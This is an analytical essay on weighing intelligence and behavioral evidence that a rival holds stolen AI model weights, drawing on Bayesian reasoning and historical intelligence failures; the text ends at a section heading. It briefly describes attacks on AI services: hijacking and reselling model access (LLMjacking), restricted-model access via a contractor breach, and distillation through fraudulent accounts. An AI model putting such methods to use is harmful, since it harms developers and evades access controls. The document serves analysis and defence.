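# Intelligence reports and behavioral evidence that a rival holds stolen AI weights

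## What has to be shown, and what kinds of evidence are there?

Weight theft is the copying of an AI model's weights without permission from the company that trained the model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a large model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Companies such as Anthropic keep their models closed-weight, which means that customers can send in questions and get answers back, but the weights stay on machines the company controls. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets roughly what the public gets with an open one.

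A government or developer that suspects a rival of holding stolen AI weights can rarely inspect the rival's computers. It has to rely on intelligence reports and on how the rival's models behave in public, and both kinds of evidence usually have several other possible explanations.

Stealing weights matters more than most industrial espionage because the thief gets something ready to use. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies in April 2026 that losing weights to China would be less like losing a blueprint and more like losing a finished product (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to find the alloys, build the factory and fail for some years, whereas weights are the output of the training run, which is the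 expensive part, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The developer also loses control over how people use the model, because it can ban a customer's account but can't recall a stolen file. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on weights in other people's hands are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about open models, but the same applies to stolen ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the price of stripping the safeguards from one published Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

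Calling weights a "finished product" needs some qualification. Weights are a long list of numbers, and using them requires knowing the architecture, meaning the order and manner in which the program combines them. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor pointed out that the file lists the blocks of numbers with their sizes and probably their names, which reveals a good deal about the architecture. Another guessed that rebuilding the rest could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had added. That range is too wide to be very informative. The same contributor thought the scenario unrealistic, since a thief who can reach the weights can very likely reach parts of the code as well. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it seems right,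 and "stealing the weights" normally means stealing enough to run them.

A stolen copy gives the thief the model as it was when taken, but not the methods for making its successor. The thief can still train the copy further.

### Three claims that people run together

"They stole the model" can mean that a copy left the developer's control (departure), that this rival has the copy (possession), or that the rival runs the copy or builds its own models on it (use). Accusers often mean all three, but evidence for one may have very little bearing on another.

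Weights that have left the developer are not necessarily in the suspected rival's hands. The intruder may be a criminal gang, another state, or an employee who copied the weights but has no buyer. Even a rival that has the weights may not be using them, since it might study the copy for weaknesses, hold it in reserve, or fail to get it working. The reverse inference is much safer, because a rival that runs a copy of closed weights must have one, and the copy must have left the developer somehow, even if only through a cloud host or a middleman.

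Behavioral evidence, meaning whatever an outsider can observe in the rival's models, bears directly only on use. A convincing match between the rival's model and the developer's would also go a long way towards establishing departure and possession. The absence of a match is not evidence against either, because a stored copy that the rival never uses has no effect on its models' test scores or answers. An analyst who finds no match in a rival's public models has learned something about those models, but almost nothing about what is on the rival's private servers.

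Unauthorised access to a running model is different from theft of its weights, because an intruder can use the model without obtaining them. In 2026, outsiders used information from a breach at the contractor Mercor to help them get into Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users (Tom's Hardware, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*). Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a criminal practice that Google's investigators call LLMjacking, in which intruders take over a company's paid access to a language model and resell it, sometimes running up more than $100,000 of charges in a day.

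### What else could explain a strong or familiar-sounding model

A rival might release a model much better than its last one, or one whose answers sound very much like those of an American competitor. Weight theft would explain either observation, but so would at least six other things, some of them far more common.

Distillation causes the most confusion. The rival sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This creates new weights that imitate the old ones, often imperfectly, and the rival never needs access to the original file. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a statement in which Anthropic called the technique widely used and legitimate, and said that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The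 complaint is about competitors who use false accounts and violate the terms of service to do it. A rival can also avoid the developer altogether by buying logs of other people's conversations with its models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct querying.

Officials' vocabulary makes this worse. According to CNN, American agencies meant distillation when they alleged "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets by Chinese AI firms in September 2026, a charge China rejects. OpenAI was more precise that year. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, it accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, but said Moonshot had not hacked its systems. A reader who sees the word "stolen" in this field should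 check what the speaker thinks was taken.

A rival may instead have stolen methods or code. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and took details of how the company designed its technology, though apparently no algorithms or training data. Grassley and Banks cite a former Google employee whom a jury convicted in 2026 of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. Such material can make a rival's next model much better without making it resemble the victim's in any detail, because the rival still trains the model itself.

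Engineers change employers, mostly lawfully, and take much the same knowledge with them, including a sense of what works and which experiments waste time. The senators' letter also mentions Chinese state programmes that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space in return for passing their knowledge back. From outside, a model that benefited from a good hire would probably look like one that benefited from a stolen design document.

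Two companies' models can resemble each other because they were trained on similar data, even if the companies had no contact. Developers use overlapping collections of public text, which now include many chatbot answers posted by users. A model trained on this text may pick up another model's phrasing, or even its name.

The rival may also have obtained its weights openly. It may hold a private licence, or it may have built on a published model and changed the label. The House committee complains that people can download an AI model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without mentioning where it came from. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which all deployed Chinese open-weight models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. This explanation deserves particular attention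 because it can produce the same close match between weights that theft would. If the suspect model and the developer's own product both descend from one published model, a test for common origin will correctly come out positive even though nobody stole anything.

Last, the rival may have built a strong model through its own work, perhaps with more computing power than outsiders thought it had. It may still have broken rules to get that computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. That would breach export policy, but it would not be evidence that Moonshot had stolen weights.

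More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. It can draw on published weights, a few million distilled answers and some real inventions, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much each contributed. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes this point about Kimi K3, saying that nobody in the public debate knew how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

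### Who holds the evidence

Intelligence reporting is information about the rival that an intelligence service gets from human sources or intercepted communications and passes on. It can bear on departure, possession or use, depending on what the source has access to. An employee of the rival might have seen the file, and an intercepted message might be about how to run it. The service that collected the material keeps it and gives everyone else a summary that disguises the source. For example, the House committee took classified briefings and attached a classified annex to its published findings, so the public can read its conclusions but cannot assess all the evidence behind them.

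If the rival sells access to its model, nearly anyone can gather behavioral evidence by questioning it, and others can repeat the test. The original developer has an advantage because it can compare the suspect model with its own unreleased versions and knows which of its models' oddities are rare. If the rival publishes its weights, outsiders can examine those too, which is a much stronger test than reading the model's answers.

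The developer's own security records are a third kind of evidence, separate from intelligence reports and behavioral evidence. They show who opened the weight files and how much data left the network, so they are the best evidence of whether a copy was taken, but they show little about where it went afterwards. An intelligence service may have heard that a rival has a copy, while only the developer can check whether its weights were taken, and neither has to tell the other. Grassley and Banks asked each company what policy it had, if any, for notifying the government when it suspects that a foreign actor has copied its weights.

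### Priors and likelihood ratios

Since almost every sign of theft can have another cause, it helps to put the reasoning into numbers, even rough ones.

The prior is the probability that an analyst gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. It is convenient to state it as odds. Odds of 1 to 50 on theft mean one chance in favour for every fifty against, or about 2%. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. The rule for combining them is short:

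odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Take an invented case. Some peculiar phrase turns up in 60% of models built on stolen weights and in 20% of comparable models with any other history. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. An analyst who began at 1 to 50 and finds the phrase in the suspect model should move to 3 to 50, which is a little under 6%. The sign is real evidence, and it has tripled the odds, but theft is still improbable. (Several signs can multiply, provided that they are independent of each other, and often they are not.)

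The weak spot in this calculation is the 20%, because "any other history" lumps together all six rival explanations. Suppose the phrase is as common in distilled models as in stolen ones, at 60%, and turns up in only 10% of the rest. If distilled models make up a fifth of the non-theft cases, the average across those cases is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, and the ratio is 3 as before. If they make up four-fifths, the average rises to 50% and the ratio drops to 1.2. The analyst then ends at 1.2 to 50, close to where she began. So every well-founded report of a rival distilling American models makes a resemblance in its answers *less* useful as a sign of weight theft, though people tend to interpret such reports differently.

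### The public record in late 2026

Where should the prior come from? Ideally from a count of past thefts, and there is hardly anything to count.

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain unlawful access to their weights, and asked about their defences. Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, that there are few known thefts of model weights but many complaints of distillation. Grassley and Banks had asked similar questions in their letters of 29 April, including whether each company believed it could robustly secure its weights against Chinese actors and how many people had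 privileged access to them, with a deadline of 26 May. None of the companies appears to have published a reply to either request by late November.

The House committee's joint report of 20 November alleges, as one of its five headline findings, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The method it describes is harvesting outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. None of the five findings alleges that anyone copied an American developer's weights, though the classified annex may contain something different.

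The closest to a confirmed case is at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. In November 2026 it disclosed that intruders had got into its systems twice the month before. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, specifies unfinished model weights. Weights therefore probably left the company's systems, though "affected" does not establish that anyone copied them. Fireworks linked the earlier intrusion to a criminal group seeking money, and the Chinese summary says the group aimed to steal and resell access to models, so the intruders may well have had no interest in the weights.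 No state or rival developer has been tied to a copy, and the models were customers' partly trained ones, far from the frontier.

Analysts can disagree about how reassuring such a thin record is. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice the theft. A victim that does notice may keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner data had been taken and the intruder seemed to be a private individual. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and there is ample motive for theft: Google's threat analysts, quoted by CNN, list model weights among the "high-value targets" for espionage. On the other hand, companies and officials have often and prominently publicised distillation, and at least some of them would probably publicise a weight theft they could prove. Given this record, one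 analyst could defend starting odds of 1 to 50 that a particular rival holds stolen weights, and another could defend 1 to 5. After a sign that triples the odds, the first would put the probability at about 6% and the second at about 38%.

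## What can human sources and intercepted communications show, and how do they mislead?

Testimony from an engineer who has seen the stolen files, or an intercepted message between two people trying to run them, could be much stronger evidence of theft than any oddity in a model's answers. But such evidence seldom reaches an analyst intact. More often, she gets a translated paragraph about what someone else saw, from an intelligence service that won't identify the witness.

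### From the event to the analyst

Suppose an employee of the rival tells a foreign intelligence officer that his company has an American model. The analyst learns something true from this only if five things went right: the employee had access to what he describes, understood it, remembered it and told the truth about it, and the officer, translator and report writer passed it on accurately. If we assume for illustration that each step has a 90% chance of going right, independently of the others, all five go right only about 59% of the time, so a report can be fairly weak even though no single step looks weak.

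In 2007 David Schum of George Mason University and Jon Morris of the CIA sorted the questions to ask about a human source into four groups, which Sources and Methods' *Evaluating HUMINT Source Reliability* (2008) summarises. Competence is whether the source is qualified to provide the information. Veracity is whether he believes what he is saying. Objectivity is whether he formed that belief from the evidence he had rather than from what he hoped or expected. Observational sensitivity is how good that evidence was. A sales manager who sincerely repeats what he heard at a company party has veracity but not competence. An infrastructure engineer may be competent and honest, but if gossip had already convinced him that his employer had stolen a model, he may assume that any large unfamiliar folder contains it. A good answer to one of these questions, such as whether the source has access, doesn't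 make up for a bad answer to another, such as whether he is honest.

Intelligence services often summarize how far to trust a report in two characters. The Admiralty code, in wide use since the 1940s, uses a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A for the most reliable sources to E for unreliable ones, with F for sources that nobody can judge yet. In the American version that Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, the numbers run from 1 for information that independent sources have confirmed to 5 for improbable information, with 6 for information that nobody can assess. A report rated B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

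Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how analysts evaluate information, have argued that scales like this hide how subjective the judgment is instead of guiding it. "Usually reliable" might mean 60% to one officer and 95% to another. The letter is based on a source's general record, but someone who was right about chip purchases may never have had access to a weight file. Anyone who comes forward for the first time gets an F, and that would probably include most people able to report a weight theft. For the number, a 2 requires information to be consistent with other relevant information, so a report scores better if it agrees with what analysts already think.

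Officers should rate the source, with a letter, and the information, with a number, separately. But they have treated the two ratings as strongly correlated since researchers first checked in the 1960s, and they tend to give the number more weight. The code has no rule for deciding whether a B5 deserves more trust than a D2. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts because it was still unclear how people judge a report whose two ratings disagree.

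The code also has no way to record ambiguity, which may be its biggest gap in this field. A report can come from an honest, well-placed source, be fully confirmed by other sources, and still leave the analyst unsure what the rival has.

### "We have the American model"

An employee who says this sentence could mean at least five things, and a good interviewer would ask for details that separate them.

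| What the speaker means | What he could describe if it were true |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Files of the right size; the names of layers; a version name that the developer never released; the machines that run the model; a model that still answers with the internet disconnected |
| Answers collected for distillation | Text files with millions of questions and answers; pools of accounts; a training run on the company's own model |
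| A resold or hijacked account | A login or access key; a price per use; a middleman; interruptions whenever the developer bans an account |
| An American model that anyone may download | The model's public name and download page |
| Nothing (a boast) | Very little that he saw himself; a claim that someone made to an investor, a boss or a recruit |

File size is a good first check on a source's account, because stolen weights and distilled training data can differ so much in size. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 500 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per weight. Ten million distilled answers of a thousand words each would fill about 60 gigabytes, so a source who remembers a 60-gigabyte folder has probably seen training data or a much smaller model. Developers of closed models mostly keep the real sizes secret, which makes the check more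 useful because an informant can't look up the right answer, but the developer can check the one he gives.

Layer names are the labels on the blocks of numbers in a weight file. Many are conventional, and an informant who recites those shows only that he knows the field. An odd label invented by one developer's engineers would be far better evidence. The name of an unreleased version falls in between, because such names leak through former employees, outside testers and the press, and a thief who took only documents would know them too.

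Hardware is harder to interpret. Running a frontier model takes many specialised chips with enough combined memory to hold it, while a resold account works from a laptop. But the rival runs its own large models on the same kind of machines, so having them is weak evidence. Complaints from its engineers about converting a model written for a type of chip the company doesn't own would be stronger evidence. The easiest question is probably whether anyone has used the model on a network with no outside connection. If so, they used a local copy of something, which rules out a resold account.

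A detail is stronger evidence when a liar or a gossip would find it hard to get right. American intelligence agencies overlooked this in Iraq, with serious consequences.

### Curveball

In October 2002 a joint National Intelligence Estimate by the American agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In the late 1990s the agencies had judged only that it *could* have them. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which investigated the failure, traced the change largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was producing germ agents in mobile factories. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the factories had ever existed.

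A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human intelligence. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that agency circulated almost 100 reports from him within the American government. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him. It claimed that he refused to speak to them, and several times claimed that he spoke no English.

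Nobody on the American side properly vetted Curveball. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a conduit and left the checking to the analysts who read its reports, but they could test only whether his story was consistent. It was. His descriptions were detailed and technically accurate, and they fitted what analysts already believed about Iraq hiding its programmes from inspectors. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* cites the commission's report that American contractors even replicated his design and found that it worked. The working design made it more believable that such a factory could exist, but it was not evidence that Iraq had one.

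There were warnings from the start. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met Curveball to find out whether he had been exposed to a germ agent in an accident he described. The officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. By early 2001 the foreign service was calling him "out of control" and could not locate him. That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators.

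That autumn a CIA division chief asked a representative of the foreign service handling Curveball for a meeting with the source. By the chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was crazy and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny this publicly if asked. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", since he assumed that the agencies had other sources. At a meeting in December, one of his senior officers argued heatedly with the CIA's leading analyst on the subject. The officer said the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst and played down the officer's doubts in his written summary.

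Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, as the National Security Archive recounts. The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's deputy director before the speech, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, at about midnight the night before it. Neither man recalled a warning. The commission could not establish exactly at what point officials had stopped passing on the doubts, but it found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had conveyed them to Powell. It also noted that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

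After the war, facts about the man's job and travel discredited his story. His office had fired him in 1995, the year he said it began its secret germ programme. He had claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and formally withdrew his reporting in May. Its best guess was that he had lied to get permanent asylum.

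Someone could invent a similar story about stolen weights, probably with less expertise, because published papers explain how companies store and run large models, and copying files is technically unremarkable. A truthful informant's account would be technically plausible, but so would that of almost any liar who has worked in the industry, so the likelihood ratio of a plausible story is close to 1. Checking the informant's employment, travel and access is more likely to expose a liar. American rules adopted after several inquiries into intelligence failures require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. Under such rules, Powell's staff would at least have learned that no American had ever been able to question the main source properly.

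Curveball seems to have been acting for himself, but other informants lie under orders. A rival's security service might send one to make a developer search for a leak that doesn't exist, or to learn from the follow-up questions how much the Americans already know. A planted source may bring genuine material to gain trust, as the volunteer who gave the CIA a Chinese document on warheads in 1995 may have done.

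### Messages, traffic and access to a network

Signals intelligence avoids some of these problems, because people who don't suspect that anyone is listening have no reason to deceive a listener. They may still boast to their boss, misunderstand their own company's files or repeat gossip, so analysts have to ask the same questions about them as they would about an informant. People who do suspect a listener can plant a message, just as a security service can plant a source. Translation can also mislead. The everyday Chinese verb 拿到, "to get hold of", could refer to a stolen file, a purchased account or an invitation to test a new model.

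Encryption often prevents an interceptor from reading messages, but the interceptor can usually still collect traffic data, which shows who contacted whom, when, and how much data moved. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to cross a connection of one gigabit per second, and a transfer of that size from a developer's network to an unfamiliar server would deserve an investigation. But companies routinely move backups and datasets that large, and an analyst can't use traffic data to distinguish a weight file from any other encrypted file of the same size. A thief can also spread the copying over weeks or compress the files first.

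Access to the rival's or the intruder's own network is much better. Someone with that access may be able to see the files on the servers, read the commands that load them and take a sample, without relying on anyone else to describe the files correctly.

Dutch surveillance of Cozy Bear, a hacking group with ties to Russia, suggests how much such access can yield. Dutch spies broke into the group's computers in mid-2014 and watched for at least a year, according to an AP report on a joint investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur. IBTimes UK's *Dutch intelligence agency spied on and took photos of Russia-linked Cozy Bear* reports that they also got into a security camera and compared the faces of people who came and went with pictures of known Russian spies. In November 2014 they alerted American officials that the group had obtained log-in details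 and emails from State Department employees. The Americans shut the intrusion down within 24 hours, according to Boing Boing (2018). The Dutch reportedly later saw the group attack the White House and the Democratic Party.

The Dutch access linked an intrusion to a particular room and the people working in it, which is usually the hardest part of attributing a hack. The victim could also check the warning against its own systems. A service with similar access to hackers who steal weights might watch the file leave, and the developer could then look for the same event in its records. That would be excellent evidence that the file was taken, but it might be poor evidence that a particular AI company has it, unless the service also saw the hackers give the file to that company.

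The public should treat even this story with some caution. The Moscow Times (2018) notes that the investigation cited six American and Dutch sources, whom readers can't question, and that the Kremlin has denied any government involvement in the hacking. The Dutch interior minister declined to address the report.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin, an attack that the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats as beyond doubt. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, mistakenly reported a second attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress soon passed a resolution giving him broad authority to use force in Vietnam. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects American signals intelligence,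 re-examined the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. He concluded that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged in the first battle.

Intercepts had made the attack look real before and after the event. Early that evening a Marine listening post at Phu Bai sent an urgent warning of possible operations against the destroyers. The Marines had caught only the first part of a longer message, which ordered boats to get ready for "military operations" and named no target. They inferred the target from the events of 2 August. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long movement, which for a boat could just be a voyage. A Navy listening post in the Philippines read the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat, but gave its version a lower priority and sent it about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.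 The commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, never knew that the Marines' warning contained an inference.

Herrick soon began to doubt that there had been an attack, and Washington wanted confirmation. An NSA translation seemed to provide it. In it, a North Vietnamese unit appeared to report shooting down two planes and sacrificing "two ships", where the Navy post's translation had two "comrades". Hanyok found that NSA had joined two separate messages into one text, and that the part about losses most likely referred to 2 August. The Vietnamese had filed the message about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, while the shooting was still going on, so it was unlikely to be a summary of the battle. NSA did not point out the times. Its analysts were working shifts of 12 to 16 hours with inexperienced linguists, and one linguist said they decided which battle the message described by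 something close to a coin toss.

Hanyok also charges that NSA's later summaries left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts, including those about the salvage work. Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy and records, disputes this in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepts that there was no attack, but says that NSA distributed its intercepts widely and that Johnson himself learned of the uncertainty over "comrades". Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Whether or not the selection was deliberate, a reader who sees only the intercepts that fit a theory can't tell how many didn't.

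Their other disagreement bears directly on stolen weights. On 2 August American listeners had heard North Vietnamese commanders track the Maddox and direct the attacking boats. On 4 August they heard no such traffic, and Hanyok concludes that no attack took place. Giles objects that missing intercepts cannot conclusively prove a negative. He is right, but silence can still be strong evidence if the listeners would normally have heard something. Suppose an attack would have produced audible traffic 90% of the time. Silence then has a 10% chance if there was an attack and is nearly certain if there wasn't, a likelihood ratio of about 10 to 1 against an attack.

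Silence from an AI company is far weaker evidence. If a service would pick up a mention of stolen weights in only 5% of the cases where a rival held them, hearing nothing raises the odds that the rival doesn't hold them by a factor of just 1/0.95, or about 1.05. An official's statement that "there is no intelligence" of a theft is therefore of little use unless he also says how likely his service would be to detect one.

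Finding no evidence of theft does not suggest that theft occurred. When inspectors failed to find Iraq's mobile factories, the CIA told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searching indicated that Iraq had hidden them well. The commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that there might be nothing to find. A rival with stolen weights would certainly try to hide them, so an empty search is only weak evidence of innocence. But it is never evidence of guilt, because a search is even more likely to find nothing when the rival has nothing to hide.

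### One claim counted several times

Circular reporting occurs when one claim reaches analysts by different routes and they mistake it for several independent claims. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff relied on five pieces of evidence that the second Tonkin attack had happened. Two of them, the claims about the planes and the "sacrificed" boats, came from the same NSA translation, so if that translation was wrong, neither could be relied on.

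The Iraq estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three, another asylum seeker, later took his story back. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report or attached the notice to it. Analysts began using the report again that July, and it went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. These people weren't all repeating Curveball, so this wasn't strictly circular reporting, but it similarly made a case that rested on one man look as if it rested on four.

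A clearer case of circular confirmation came after the invasion of Iraq. American forces captured two trailers that were almost certainly for making hydrogen, but the CIA assessed them as probable germ factories. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and identified parts similar to those he had described. The trailers seemed to confirm his account, but his identification was itself being used to confirm that they were germ factories.

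An analyst who treats two reports with the same origin as independent will overestimate the chance that the rival has the weights. Suppose a source would report stolen weights 60% of the time if the rival had them, and 10% of the time if it didn't, because of lying, rumour or confusion with distillation. His report has a likelihood ratio of 6, so an analyst who starts at odds of 1 to 50 moves to 6 to 50, or about 11%. A second report of the same quality, from someone who saw the files himself, takes her to 36 to 50, or about 42%. If the second person only heard it from the first, she should stay at 11%. She can't tell which is the case from the reports, because the intelligence service has disguised both sources. She has to ask the service whether the reports could have a common origin, and the service has to be willing to find out.

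Press coverage can easily cause circular reporting about AI. An American official accuses a Chinese company of theft, meaning distillation. The company's employees read the coverage and joke or grumble about it, and one of them tells a foreign contact that everyone at work says they have the American model. The contact's report then reaches Washington as apparent confirmation from inside the company. An interviewer can often catch this by asking when the employee first heard the claim and what he had seen for himself before that.

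The press accounts of Cozy Bear follow the same pattern, though harmlessly. At least half a dozen outlets carried the story in English, and all of their accounts trace back to the same Dutch investigation. Details changed in the retelling. NL Times puts the hacked camera in a hallway, while IBTimes UK puts it outside the building. A reader who counted each outlet as a separate source would have greatly overestimated how well the story was confirmed.

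Confidence about one subject can also raise confidence about another. The WMD Commission quotes a CIA analyst as saying that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons "was built on the BW confidence", meaning confidence about biological weapons, for which the agencies relied on Curveball. Similarly, people who are sure that a company distils American models may need less convincing that it has stolen weights. This is partly reasonable, since a company that breaks one rule may be more willing to break another. But a company that distils models has less need to steal weights, and informants and eavesdroppers could mistake its talk about copying American models for talk about theft.

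### What would come close to proof

A copy of the files recovered from a machine that the rival controls would come closest to proof. If it matched the developer's original, there would be little doubt that the files had left the developer and that the rival held them. To show use, investigators would also want logs or commands from the rival's servers that show the rival loading the copy and sending it work. The intelligence service should keep careful records of where, when and how it got the files, because a service that can copy files out of a network can often put files in, and the accused company would certainly suggest that it had planted them.

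Finding a copy of the stolen weights with a criminal broker or on an employee's private laptop wouldn't establish that the rival company has one.

A photographed directory listing would be weaker evidence. If it showed the right file sizes, the developer's unusual layer names and an unreleased version name, the developer would have to take it very seriously. But the listing couldn't settle the matter alone, because a thief might have stolen a small configuration file containing the same names but not the weights.

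Most other findings fall well short of showing that a rival holds stolen weights. An informant's statement, an intercepted boast, a large encrypted transfer and a leaked version name all have possible explanations that don't involve weights. Several together would be more persuasive if they had separate origins, and an intelligence service might reasonably use them to decide where to look next.

An informant with access may be able to get better evidence by copying a small part of a weight file. One megabyte holds about half a million weights at two bytes each. Nobody could guess or reconstruct a run of numbers that long, so if the developer found an exact match in its own files, that would prove somebody outside the company had at least part of the real weights. The intelligence service would still have to establish that its informant had copied them from the rival's machines, which would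 require knowing much more about him than the Americans knew about Curveball before the Iraq war.

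## Is a sudden gain in a rival's ability a sign of theft?

A sudden gain in a rival's ability is weak evidence of theft. Any analyst can check for one by looking up the test scores of the rival's models, while few will ever have an informant inside the company. A company that releases a model far better than its last one may have stolen it, but AI companies quite often improve sharply without stealing anything, and a company that has stolen weights may have good reasons to hide the benefit.

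### Measuring the jump

All developers' models improve with time, so an analyst has to compare the rival's new model with what its own earlier trend predicts. Any improvement beyond that prediction is a capability jump.

She first needs a scale. Scores on a single test are too erratic: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that AI models went from 28% to 80% in ten months on a test about furniture assembly. Epoch, a research organisation, also combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does something similar by treating models as students in an exam. As CAISI (2026) explains, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and

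chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

Next, the analyst fits a straight line through the rival's earlier scores, extends it to the date of the new release, and subtracts:

miss = actual score − score predicted by the line

She compares the miss with the standard deviation of the earlier scores around the line, which measures their usual scatter. Suppose the line predicts 152, the standard deviation is 2.5, and the new model scores 157. The miss is 5 points, or two standard deviations. If the scatter follows the normal bell curve, about one release in 44 should land at least that far above the line.

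In practice it will happen more often, because most rivals have released only a handful of models and the standard deviation is therefore a rough estimate. With five earlier releases, the usual correction (Student's t distribution) raises the chance from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 14, even before allowing for error in the trend line. Epoch AI allows for both kinds of error when it forecasts the best score in the industry. Its trend line is fitted to 13 models, yet its 90% range for the score of a new record-holder in mid-July 2026 still ran from 160 to 169.

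A model's score can also change from one version of the data to the next. Epoch gave Meta's Muse Spark 155.1 in its May 2026 data and 152.6 in September, a change as large as the standard deviation in the example. Scores depend on the prompt too. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer supplied.

The analyst must also choose which trend to fit, and someone who wants to find a jump can usually find a trend line that produces one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about four points above a line through the company's five earlier releases, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put its preliminary score "exactly on the Chinese trend line".

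### Watching many releases

The 1 in 44 applies to one release chosen in advance. An analyst who watches 20 releases has a much higher chance of seeing at least one miss that large:

1 − (43/44)^20 ≈ 37%

If nobody has stolen anything, and each of 20 independent releases has a 1 in 14 chance of a sudden jump in ability, the chance that at least one model jumps is about 77%. If one does, officials and journalists will ask about that model, and few of them will mention the other 19.

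One remedy is a higher threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 20 releases near 5%, the analyst needs a miss that happens by luck only once in 400 releases. In the example, that raises the threshold from 157 to 159. She should also choose the line, the tests and the threshold before the release. CAISI committed in advance to a set of benchmarks for its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that the results couldn't influence the selection.

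These precautions deal with luck. A jump may be perfectly real and still have nothing to do with theft.

### What a stolen copy would look like

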